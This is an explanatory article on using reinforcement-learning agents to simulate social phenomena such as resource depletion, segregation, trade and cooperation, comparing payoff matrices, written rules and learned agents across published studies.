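# Simulating social phenomena with reinforcement-learning agents

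## Social simulation, games and reinforcement learning

Researchers who simulate social phenomena with reinforcement-learning agents build a small artificial world, fill it with programs that learn by trial and error, and record what the group ends up doing. They have used the method to study how users exhaust or preserve a shared resource, how norms take hold and how stereotypes persist. The method takes the idea of growing a society inside a computer from social simulation, its description of conflicting interests from game theory, and its learning rule from machine learning. In *Sorrel*, a paper that introduces software for such experiments, Gelpí, Ju and colleagues (2025) give a common reason for combining the three fields. Older mathematical models captured cultural transmission and inequality between groups, they write, but could include little about how individuals learn and represent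 their world.

### Agent-based models and Schelling's checkerboard

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents interact and the modeller observes the resulting group pattern instead of specifying it. The standard example, which needs no computer, comes from Schelling (1971), *Dynamic Models of Segregation*. Schelling took a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and scattered 138 tokens over it at random, in equal numbers of two kinds, leaving a third of the squares empty. A token stays where it is if at least half of the tokens on the eight squares around it are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest vacant square that meets this condition, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Schelling moved the dissatisfied tokens one at a time, including any that became dissatisfied along the way, until every token met the condition.

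At the start, 43 tokens were discontented, and on average about half of a token's neighbours were of its own kind (46% for one kind, 53% for the other). On one of the finished boards, those shares had risen to about four-fifths and five-sixths, and 54 tokens had no neighbour of the other kind, up from 13. Yet the rule never required more than half. Segregation was also avoidable under the rule. On a full board, a chequered pattern gives every token away from the edge four neighbours of each kind, which is enough, but tokens moving one at a time don't end up in that pattern.

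The size of the demand matters a great deal. Like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when the demand was about one-third, and by upwards of four to one when it was one-half or more. Later papers use different versions of the inequality, and so did Schelling. According to *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* (2009), his 1978 retelling required "something more than one-third" of each dime or penny's neighbours to be alike. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, points out that Schelling also never specified what happens when two satisfactory squares are equally near, or when there is none, so anyone who programs the model has to decide.

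Schelling left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, but he did not claim that either was weaker than the process on his board. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to produce strong segregation, though not that they did so in any particular city. An observer therefore cannot infer people's motives from a map of segregation.

### Social dilemmas, equilibrium and shared resources

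Schelling's tokens follow one fixed rule and never anticipate each other. Game theory starts instead from players who choose, and whose results depend on what the others choose. The simplest description of such a situation is a payoff matrix, a table with one entry for each combination of choices. In the donation game, one of the basic cases in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a player who cooperates pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the table looks like this, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

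| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Economists call such a choice dominant. If both players defect, each gets 0, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which what benefits each individual leaves the group worse off.

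Mutual defection is also the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who switches from it to cooperation falls from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches to defection rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium can also involve random choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each move at random with probability one third. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, use that game as a warning, because nobody wins a rock-paper-scissors tournament by playing the equilibrium. Winners exploit their opponents' habits. Finding an equilibrium shows where play could settle, but not how players would get there or whether they would.

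Many of the dilemmas in this field concern common-pool resources, such as fisheries, groundwater and grazing land. It is hard to exclude people from these resources, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, separate the stock (the fish in the lake) from the flow (the fish that can be caught each season), which depends on how much stock is left. Suppose ten boats share a lake, and an extra fish landed today is worth 1 to the boat that lands it but destroys 3 in future catches, spread evenly over all ten. The boat gains 1 and loses 0.3, while the group loses 2 overall. Every boat has the same incentive, and a single crew that holds back still bears its share of the damage the others do. Theory therefore predicts that the users will deplete the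 resource, but real communities often avoid this. That discrepancy is a large part of why researchers wanted models in which behaviour can change with experience.

### Markov games

A payoff matrix squeezes a whole fishing season into one choice. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, spreads the choice over many time steps in a world that changes as the players act. In the version that Perolat and colleagues use, it has these parts:

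- A finite set of states $S$. One state records everything about the world at one moment: how many fish are in each part of the lake and where each boat is.
- An observation function $O(s,i)$, which fixes how much of state $s$ reaches player $i$. For a boat this might be only the water close by.
- A set of actions $A^i$ for each player $i$, such as moving one square or casting a net.
- A transition function $T$, which takes the current state and everybody's actions and gives a probability for each possible next state. The breeding of the fish belongs here.
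- A reward function $r^i$ for each player, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions. In the lake, each boat's reward could be its own catch.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, not on earlier ones. A repeated prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with the same payoff matrix in every round. A Markov game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the usual setting for reinforcement learning.

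A player's policy, $\pi^i(a \mid o^i)$, gives the probability of each action after each observation. The return is the total reward over an episode. Often the modeller discounts it, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$:

$$R^i = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r^i_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a fish caught ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a fish caught now. In a model of a fishery, the discount factor is a social assumption as well as a technical convenience, because an agent with a low $\gamma$ gains almost no discounted reward from leaving fish to breed.

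### Learning by trial and error

Q-learning is a simple way for an agent to find a good policy without a description of the world. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: an estimate of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it revises one entry:

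$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the weight on the newest experience. In this example, the current entry is 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 0.9. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best entry is 3. The value estimated from this experience alone is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The new entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1.8 + 0.37 = 2.17, where 0.9 is one minus the learning rate, not the discount. If the same experience happened again and the next state's best entry was still 3, the value would rise to 2.323, and with enough repetition it would approach 3.7.

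Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts Q-learning with dynamic programming, the older method for the same kind of problem. Dynamic programming requires the transition probabilities and rewards in advance and updates every state in each sweep. Q-learning learns from samples of what happened and updates one entry at a time, but it converges much more slowly. It also requires exploration, since an agent that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover that another was better. A common remedy is the ε-greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest entry most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks any action at random. Mathematicians have proved that the table converges to the right values for a single agent in a fixed world, given enough exploration and a suitable schedule for the learning rate.

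A table stops being practical when the observation is an image, because almost every image is new. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the observation as input and produces one estimated value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the estimate and the target in square brackets above. The target, the rewards and the exploration rule can stay the same. The network also generalises, so experience in one part of the lake changes the estimates for similar-looking parts that the agent has never visited. However, as Rawat notes, proofs of global convergence mostly do not extend beyond tables, so deep Q-learning loses that guarantee.

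### Several learners in one world

The most direct way to train a population is to give each agent its own table or network and its own rewards, and to apply the single-agent update unchanged. Such agents are called independent learners. The update has no term for the other agents' actions, so each agent treats the others as part of its environment. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) call this the fully independent case and note that in other designs agents share some or all of their network weights, which can change what the results mean.

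Shoham and colleagues accept the shortcut when the other players' choices follow a fixed distribution, but explain that it can fail when those players adapt. Early in training on the lake, the boats move almost at random, and one agent's entry for heading to the eastern bay climbs to 2.17. The other agents' entries for the bay rise too. Soon all the boats are there, the catch per boat drops, and the entry is too high, although neither the fish nor the rules of the lake have changed. When the agent corrects it and goes elsewhere, the others' entries become wrong in turn. The correct values keep changing because the other agents are learning, so the single-agent proof no longer applies.

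Learners also affect what the others learn. In one of Shoham and colleagues' examples, the row player always earns more from Down than from Up (2 rather than 1 if the column player picks Left, and 4 rather than 3 if the column player picks Right). But a column player who keeps meeting Down will settle on Left, which leaves the row player with 2. A row player who keeps playing Up teaches the column player to answer with Right, and earns 3. The algorithm's settings can also affect the outcome. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that a low exploration rate, a small learning rate and a high weight on future rewards favoured cooperation. Of these three settings, only the weight on future rewards has an obvious counterpart in the social situation.

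### Describing learners and prescribing algorithms

Whether all this instability is a nuisance or a finding depends on what the researcher wants to know. Shoham and colleagues complained that work on multi-agent learning ran several aims together, and they counted five. Prescriptive researchers want to know how an agent should learn, whether for a team's common payoff or for its own reward among strangers; Shoham and colleagues list those as two agendas. Descriptive researchers want to know how learners in fact behave in each other's company. (The remaining two use learning to compute equilibria, or examine which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another.)

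If ten boats learn to empty the lake of fish, an engineer looking for the best-performing algorithm records a failure and tries another, but a social scientist may treat the empty lake as the finding. Rawat similarly distinguishes an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, from a "control culture", which tries to act in it, and observes that the two use the word "model" differently. To an econometrician, a model is a set of restrictions that data could refute, while to a reinforcement-learning researcher it is closer to a simulator.

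Researchers have come to use the label "descriptive" more loosely over the years. Shoham and colleagues used it for formal models that agree with how people, animals or organisations behave, and they asked researchers to give a strong justification for their choice of learning rule. Perolat and colleagues apply the label to a study of how deep Q-learners behave together, without first showing that people learn that way. Findings from such a study describe a population of algorithms, and applying them to people requires further argument.

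### From written rules to deep learning

Social simulation is almost as old as the programmable computer. According to Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, the first social-science doctoral thesis based on computer simulation appeared only about five years after the first such machine, the ENIAC, began operating. James Sakoda's 1949 dissertation included a checkerboard model of group attitudes, twenty years before Schelling (1969) described one in *Models of Segregation*. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, in a qualified sense, an instance of the version Sakoda published in 1971. Agents in this tradition mostly followed written rules, as in Sugarscape, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 simulation of agents gathering sugar on a grid. Learning models had a separate origin. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious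 play, in which a player responds to the observed frequencies of an opponent's past moves. Psychologists and economists added rules that make an action more likely after it has paid off, among them the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev models. Researchers have continued to use these small models. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that the Bush–Mosteller rule roughly reproduces the conditions under which people on a fixed network do and do not cooperate more. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, both the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev rules fitted people's play in a public goods game better than a rival learning rule did.

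Deep learning changed what simulated agents could perceive and do. Holme and Tsvetkova credit the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go master Lee Sedol with reviving interest in reinforcement learning, and Hertz and colleagues date the first social studies with such agents to 2016 and 2017. Most of these studies, including the commons study by Perolat and colleagues, set the classic dilemmas in small simulated worlds with space and time. Within a few years, researchers were also studying norms, communication, social roles and stereotypes, and in 2021 a group led by Joel Leibo released Melting Pot, a shared suite of test environments. These environments are hard to extend without knowing two programming languages, which is one reason Gelpí and colleagues wrote Sorrel for social scientists. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have used language models as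 the simulated people, while work on agents that learn from scratch through reward has continued.

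## Choosing between payoff matrices, written rules and learning agents

Some questions about a shared resource can be answered with arithmetic, without the heavy computation of training agents from scratch. Suppose twelve users harvest from the same stock, and each can take one extra unit or leave it. Each extra unit is worth 1 to the user who takes it but reduces the value of the group's future harvests by 2.4. This loss is spread evenly, so each user, including the taker, loses 0.2. If *k* of the other eleven take an extra unit, a user who also takes one ends up with 1 − 0.2(*k* + 1), and a user who leaves it ends up with −0.2*k*.

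| Others who take | Payoff from taking | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 11 | −1.4 | −2.2 |

Taking is better by 0.8 in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. The only Nash equilibrium is for all twelve to take, and each then loses 1.4, whereas each would get 0 if none of them took. A fee of slightly more than 0.8 per unit would remove the incentive to take. In general, with *n* users and a group cost of *c* per unit, the taker gains 1 − *c*/*n* while the group loses *c* − 1, so there is a dilemma whenever *c* is between 1 and *n*.

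### What the modeller has to know

Nobody can write this table without first settling several facts about the fishery:

- Users have two options, and all of them can carry out either one without practice.
- The twelfth unit does as much damage as the first, however much stock is left.
- The damage falls equally on everyone, wherever they harvest.
- Users choose at the same moment, and nobody can watch, obstruct or punish anybody else.

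In a real fishery, these may be what a researcher wants to find out. The table can represent only how much people harvest, but Hertz and colleagues cite studies of long-lasting fisheries in which the rules mostly concern where, when and how they harvest.

Hertz and colleagues draw on a distinction between small and large worlds that the statistician L. J. Savage made in 1954. People can always plan ahead in a small world, but in a large one they sometimes have to explore. A modeller who represents a fishery with a simple payoff matrix treats it as a small world. That may be reasonable for twelve neighbours who know the size of the stock and face a single decision, but it is much less so for newcomers who have yet to discover where the fish breed. Hertz and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not strictly binary.

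### What learning agents add

In a learning model, the modeller replaces the table with a simulated lake and writes rules for how the fish breed and what a boat can do in one step. The modeller then measures the figure instead of setting it at 2.4, and it can differ between places and seasons. The modeller does not have to name the strategies either. In the commons that Perolat and colleagues built, agents learned to keep others away from part of the resource, though no action was labelled "exclude". *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier study whose agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, though they could equally have divided it into territories.

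Agents must also learn how to carry out a strategy. An agent that can only step, turn and pick things up has to learn a sequence of movements before it can cooperate, and some skills depend on others. In a simulated barter economy that Hertz and colleagues describe, agents first learned to grow fruit for themselves, then to grow what they were good at and trade it. An agent could learn to live as a merchant, growing nothing and profiting from price differences, only when others were trading.

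Space and timing matter too. Players of a repeated matrix game can take turns, so Hertz and colleagues go too far when they argue that matrix games cannot represent rotation systems because the players move simultaneously. But a matrix leaves out the time it takes to walk between the river and the orchard, which determines how long a turn should last.

Agents have limited memory and perception. In one simulated world, groups were more likely to settle on planting brightly coloured berries than dull ones. Bright pixels have larger numerical values, so the networks learn about them faster. People also notice bright things first, but a researcher would have to show that the similarity is more than superficial.

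### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) accepted that realism alone would not justify a more complex model, because Occam's razor favours a simpler model that leads to the same conclusions. They based their case for learning agents on two games that contain the same kind of payoff matrix but respond in opposite ways to the same change.

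In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple reappears after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The players in both games were independent deep Q-learners that saw only part of the grid. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by the rate of firing in Gathering and by lone hunting in Wolfpack. After 40 million training steps, the Gathering agents fired more where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer.

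To extract a payoff matrix from each game, the researchers first trained agents under conditions that led to cooperative behaviour and others under conditions that led to defection. They then paired the trained policies in every combination, let them play, and averaged the returns. This gives four numbers: *R* for each player when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, and, when they differ, *T* for the defector and *S* for the cooperator. The result is a social dilemma if

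$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if there is also greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. A prisoner's dilemma has both. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering turned out to be of this type. Two aggressive players keep knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas too, along with games that had only greed or only fear.

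The researchers then gave the agents larger neural networks, which they interpret as greater cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that greater capacity helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder. In Gathering that is defection, because hitting a moving rival takes aim, while picking apples hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack it is cooperation, because two wolves have to coordinate their approach, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner.

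The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the structure of the games, and the comparison involved only two network sizes. A game theorist could subtract a penalty for aiming from the payoff for defection, but would first need to know which behaviour was harder, and by how much for each kind of learner, which a payoff matrix doesn't show.

### What the modeller gives up

The condition that *c* lies between 1 and *n* holds for every fishery that fits the twelve-user description, but a learning study yields results only for the settings its authors tried. Mapping Gathering at ten apple delays and ten removal times, with five seeds for each combination, would take 500 training runs, or 20 billion steps at 40 million per run. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) describes such simulations as computationally demanding, highly random and hard to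 interpret because they have so many free settings.

The policies are hard to read as well. Schelling's rule can be stated in one sentence, whereas even the small networks in Gathering have more than 30,000 adjustable weights. The modeller also loses a clear solution concept. In the payoff game, anyone can check that no user gains by changing their own choice alone. With trained agents, the result is whatever policies they had when training stopped, and showing that these form an equilibrium takes further work.

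*Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (Tilbury, 2022) examines whether reinforcement learning addresses four long-standing criticisms of agent-based economics: the computation required, the arbitrary choice of rules for the agents, the difficulty of interpreting results, and the different outcomes that can follow from identical starting conditions. Learning helped only with the arbitrary rules, and it probably increased the computation required. The paper is a short literature review without experiments of its own, but the Gathering figures support the same conclusion.

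### Written rules and learned segregation

Still, the complaint about arbitrary rules is serious. Barfuss and colleagues repeat the charge of "garbage-in-garbage-out" against agent-based models whose rules have no basis in theory or data. Schelling's model is among the simplest agent-based models, and *Aging effects in Schelling segregation model* names its lack of history or memory as a main limitation.

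Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales (2020), in *Segregation dynamics with reinforcement learning and agent based modeling*, replaced Schelling's fixed rule with deep Q-learning. Two types of agent live on a 50 × 50 grid and can stay still or move one square at a time. Agents of the same type share a network. Part of the reward is *s* − α*d*, where *s* and *d* are the numbers of like and unlike agents within an 11 × 11 window, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With ten like and six unlike agents in view, this part of the reward is 10 if α is 0 and 4 if α is 1. Over ten runs at each setting, high values of α led quickly to separate clusters, intermediate values did so slowly, and low values left the population mixed for much longer.

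This result is less surprising than Schelling's, because his tokens segregated even though they were content in an evenly mixed neighbourhood. Sert and colleagues treat α as the counterpart of Schelling's threshold, but their agents are never content, because each additional neighbour of the same type increases their reward. At α = 1, the model comes close to rewarding agents for segregation itself.

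Learning does allow agents to balance two competing motives without a written rule for the compromise. Sert and colleagues added a reward of up to 100 for "interaction" with the other type, and the population mixed even at α = 1. They conclude that interdependence can bring about integration. In their model, however, an agent interacts by moving onto the other's square, which removes the other agent from the world. The researchers call this hostile and suggest reading it as emigration. A new agent then appears at a random location, and these arrivals would mix the population to some extent whatever the agents had learned.

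Older agents in the model also had more segregated surroundings. In US census data, Sert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 between a measure of racial segregation and a neighbourhood's median age, and they took this as confirmation. But an agent deep inside a cluster of its own type has few neighbours that could remove it, so survivors would collect there even if age had no effect on behaviour. The census correlation accounts for 16% of the variance, and many other causes could produce it.

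### RAND's comparison

Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, made a more direct comparison in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models* (2020). They kept two existing simulations and replaced the written decision rule of some agents with a learned one.

In the minority game, 301 agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1, and those on the less popular side win. Each ordinary agent holds two randomly drawn strategies, which specify a choice for every pattern of the last two winning sides, and plays whichever would have won more often so far. With 300 such agents, the winning side followed a repeating sequence: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Predicting the next winner requires the last three results, because 1, 1 is sometimes followed by 1 and sometimes by 0. A single learning agent that remembered three results came to win every time.

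The same learner often failed against a newly drawn population, whose sequence of 0 and 1 labels could be arranged differently. Training it against a fresh population each time solved the problem only once its memory was six results long. When three of ten players were learners, they improved with training, but a comparison with the ordinary rule was inconclusive.

The influenza model has about ten thousand simulated residents of Portland, Oregon, who decide each year whether to be vaccinated. RAND had based the original decision rule partly on surveys of how experience with flu changes people's behaviour. For this test, the researchers used a simplified version that left out, for example, the influence of doctors' recommendations. A learner rewarded for the number of seasons it went without flu avoided infection more often than agents following the simplified rule, by a couple of percentage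 points on average. *Modeling Agent Behaviors for Policy Analysis Via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the published version, reports in its abstract that learned models "can outperform" the default ones.

Better performance is an odd test for a model of a population, though. The reward did not include a penalty for the cost or inconvenience of vaccination, so a good learner would presumably get vaccinated every year, which many people don't do. A rule based on surveys may be worse at avoiding flu because it is closer to what people do. Osoba and colleagues claim that learned policies can represent real decisions if the modeller knows what real people value, but the experiment did not test that condition.

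### Is game theory opinionated?

Koster and colleagues call game theory a "deeply opinionated modeling language" because everything in such a model must end up in a payoff matrix or something equivalent. The modeller therefore has to know, or be willing to assume, how individual choices combine to create incentives. They grant that this has worked well for competition between a few large firms and for Cold War diplomacy, but think it works badly where social and ecological processes interact in ways nobody fully understands.

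The charge is fair against the twelve-user table, where the 2.4 and its even spread are assumptions, but it is too broad against game theory as a whole. Evolutionary models follow strategies as they spread through a population, spatial models put the players on a grid or network, and other models let the environment change along with the strategies. Barfuss and colleagues review work of all three kinds. The Markov game in which learning agents are trained is itself a game-theoretic model. Hertz and colleagues limit their claim, in a footnote, to the classical toolkit of two players and two actions. They also note that selfish agents should fail to cooperate in social dilemmas under both approaches, and that researchers using either one have had to add social preferences to match what people do.

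Learning models also depend on many assumptions. Modellers still have to specify how actions change the world and what each agent earns at every step, though they don't have to add up the long-run consequences. They also choose how far an agent can see, how much it discounts the future and how large its network is. In Gathering and Wolfpack, changing the discounting or the network size changed how often agents defected. These assumptions are harder to find than those of the payoff game, which a critic can read in four lines, because some of them are in the code.

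### Learning rules that reduce to equations

A simple learning rule lets a modeller include learning and still prove some results. In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied two players who repeat a social dilemma and learn by a version of the Bush–Mosteller rule. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicates and analyses their model. Each player has a probability *p* of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the payoff that counts as satisfactory. After each round, the player subtracts the aspiration level from the payoff and scales the result to a number between −1 and 1. A positive number makes the action just taken more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the learning rate *l* sets the size of the change.

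In one of their examples, *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the aspiration level is 2. The scaled gaps are then 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. If both players currently cooperate with the same probability *p*, weighting the four possible outcomes by how often they occur gives the average change in one round:

$$\Delta p = l\,(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p - p^2\right)$$

This is zero at *p* ≈ 0.37 and at *p* = 1. Cooperation tends to rise below 0.37 and fall above it, so the players hover around that value, which Izquierdo and colleagues call a self-correcting equilibrium. At full cooperation, both players get 3, which exceeds their aspiration, so neither has any reason to change. The players can move from the self-correcting equilibrium to full cooperation by luck. Each round of joint cooperation shrinks the remaining distance to *p* = 1 by a quarter when *l* is 0.5, but by only about 3% when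 *l* is 1/16, so slow learners need a longer lucky streak than fast learners. Flache and Macy (2002) call this escape "stochastic collusion" and show that the Roth–Erev rule predicts it too.

Even here the averaged equation can mislead. Just below *p* = 1, the average change in *p* is negative, yet *p* rises for most pairs because joint cooperation is by far the most likely outcome. Izquierdo and colleagues warn that the equation predicts long-run behaviour poorly. They also found that occasional mistakes can change the dynamics dramatically. An agent that defects by accident against a cooperator receives a payoff of 4, which rewards the mistake.

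Later work extends the approach to worlds that change. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) derives equations for Q-learning and two related algorithms. It assumes that agents gather unlimited experience between updates, which averages out the randomness. Barfuss and colleagues apply such equations to a commons with two states, prosperous and degraded. Each of two agents does better in the short run by defecting, but each defector adds 0.1 to the probability of collapse at each step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is 0.01 per step.

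With a discount factor below 0.7, the agents always ended up defecting. Above 0.85 they always ended up cooperating, without any reciprocity or punishment. In between, the outcome depended on where they started and could also depend on how the discount factor had changed. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised it while the agents went on learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating down to 0.7. The equations take so little computation that the researchers could try 250 starting points for each discount factor. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) continues this work on patience and cooperation.

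Patience does not always increase cooperation. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily, probably because knocking out a rival brings rewards only later. Agents in a two-state commons cannot knock out rivals. The averaging also removes the randomness of real learning, which Barfuss and colleagues report makes cooperation considerably more likely.

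### Criteria for choosing

The right way to model the twelve harvesters depends on the question. The payoff game is enough to work out whether a fee of 0.9 per unit would stop them, because the options are known and everyone can carry them out. Written rules are better if surveys or field data show how harvesters decide and the question is what those decisions produce together. Learning equations suit questions about patience, learning speed or history, as long as a few states can describe the lake. Deep learning agents are worth the extra effort if the modeller cannot list the strategies in advance, or if the answer is likely to depend on how hard each strategy is to carry out, as it did in Gathering. For example, they would suit the question of whether the harvesters would divide the lake into territories.

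There are also situations in which a modeller should not use learning agents:

- A simpler model already gives the same answer.
- The reward comes close to describing the behaviour that the model is supposed to explain, as in the segregation model at α = 1.
- Nobody knows what the people in question value, so there is no basis for choosing the reward.
- The budget covers only a few runs, too few to separate a pattern from chance.
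- People would settle the matter by quick reasoning or prior knowledge. As Hertz and colleagues point out, deep learning agents usually start from random networks and learn slowly, while people bring a lifetime of experience.

A modeller can also combine these tools by writing the payoff game first, training agents in a richer world, and then extracting an empirical matrix, as Leibo and colleagues did, to see what the extra detail changed. Barfuss and colleagues suggest reducing the richer world to a few important states instead of a single matrix. For a fishery, that would preserve the difference between a healthy stock and a collapsed one.

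## Specifying the world, the agents and their rewards

A learning model makes assumptions about the map, the available actions, what the agents see, how they learn and what rewards they receive. Some of these assumptions account for much of the result.

### The map and the resource

Many studies use a world called Clean Up. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with five agents, an apple field and a river some distance away. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at every step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a threshold they stop growing. Any agent can clean the stretch of river in front of it, but cleaning earns no reward. An agent can also fine another, which lowers its own reward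 by 1 and the other agent's by 50. Each episode begins with the waste just above the threshold, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river.

Hertz and colleagues reduce the game to a two-by-two matrix with the choices Clean and Eat, which leaves out the walk between the river and the apples. If the river ran through the orchard, agents would lose much less eating time by cleaning, and the dilemma might disappear.

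Starting positions also affect what agents learn. In the original game they are random, but *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) always starts two of its four agents near the apples and two near the waste. Under one training method, an agent that started by the apples learned to monopolise them, while one that started by the waste spent most of its time cleaning. The unequal placement was deliberate, to sharpen the conflict between fairness and efficiency, but a modeller who did the same by accident could mistake the result for a class division that the agents had developed on their own.

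### What the agents can do

The list of actions available to agents can settle a question that the model seems to leave open. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world called Fruit Market with five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer picks two apples from a ripe tree in one step, but at a ripe banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step of picking two bananas, so it waits 20 steps on average. Yet it earns a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards, so both groups have a strong reason to trade.

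To trade, a player advertises one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas. When two players within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit between their inventories in a single step. Nobody can take fruit from another player's inventory or receive fruit without giving any in return. The agents still have to learn what to produce, when to make an offer and what price to ask. But the program itself secures property and enforces contracts, so the model cannot show how a society develops these protections. Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanics "encode a partial solution to the challenge of trading".

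Agents given simpler actions, either only dropping fruit on the ground or only handing it to a neighbour, soon stopped using them. An agent that has just dropped an apple does best in the short run by picking it up and eating it. Another variant added an action that accepts the best offer nearby. Banana Farmers then earned almost 1,500 per episode and Apple Farmers just over 1,000, although the rules for the two roles are symmetric. Without that action, both earned about 1,000.

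Garbus and Pollack (2023) got trade from generic actions in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their four agents can move, wait, and pick up or drop either of two foods. Fruit grows on the left of the map and greens on the right. An agent earns 0.1 per step while it eats one food and 1 while it eats both. A day is too short to gather both foods, and at night an agent loses up to 10 per step unless it stays near a campfire in the middle of the map.

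For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents foraged by day and waited out the night without exchanging anything, but then they began to trade. Two agents would stand a square apart, each drop half a unit of food, and swap places to collect what the other had left. When the researchers took control of one partner and tried to cheat, the other took its food back every time. But an outsider controlled by the researchers was able to steal from seven of the eight pairs.

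In one of the five main trials, however, one agent left some greens on the ground for a rival before trading with its partner, and the rival went off to collect them. When the researchers stopped the agent from leaving the food, the rival got in the way of the exchange. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal or person lets others take food because defending it isn't worth the effort or risk. The pattern returned in three of ten further trials with unequal food supplies. A researcher who had run only one trial could have concluded either that agents trade in orderly pairs or that they leave food for rivals who would otherwise interfere.

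Generic actions alone did not lead agents to trade. Without the night penalty, agents sometimes dropped food they would never eat, but nobody gave anything in return. Garbus and Pollack attribute the penalty's effect mainly to the campfire, which keeps agents idle and close together for long periods. But the penalty also stops agents from gathering both foods for themselves, so removing it changes both conditions at once. A fairer test would keep the campfire but let agents forage for both foods, or remove the campfire but still prevent them from gathering both.

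### What the agents see

In Allelopathic Harvest, the world where bright berries had an advantage over dull ones, 24 agents share 685 berry plants of five colours. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) made berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so everyone would eat more if the whole field were one colour. But each agent gets a reward of 2 for each berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other, so agents with different favourites disagree about which colour to choose. Replanting also takes time that an agent could spend eating.

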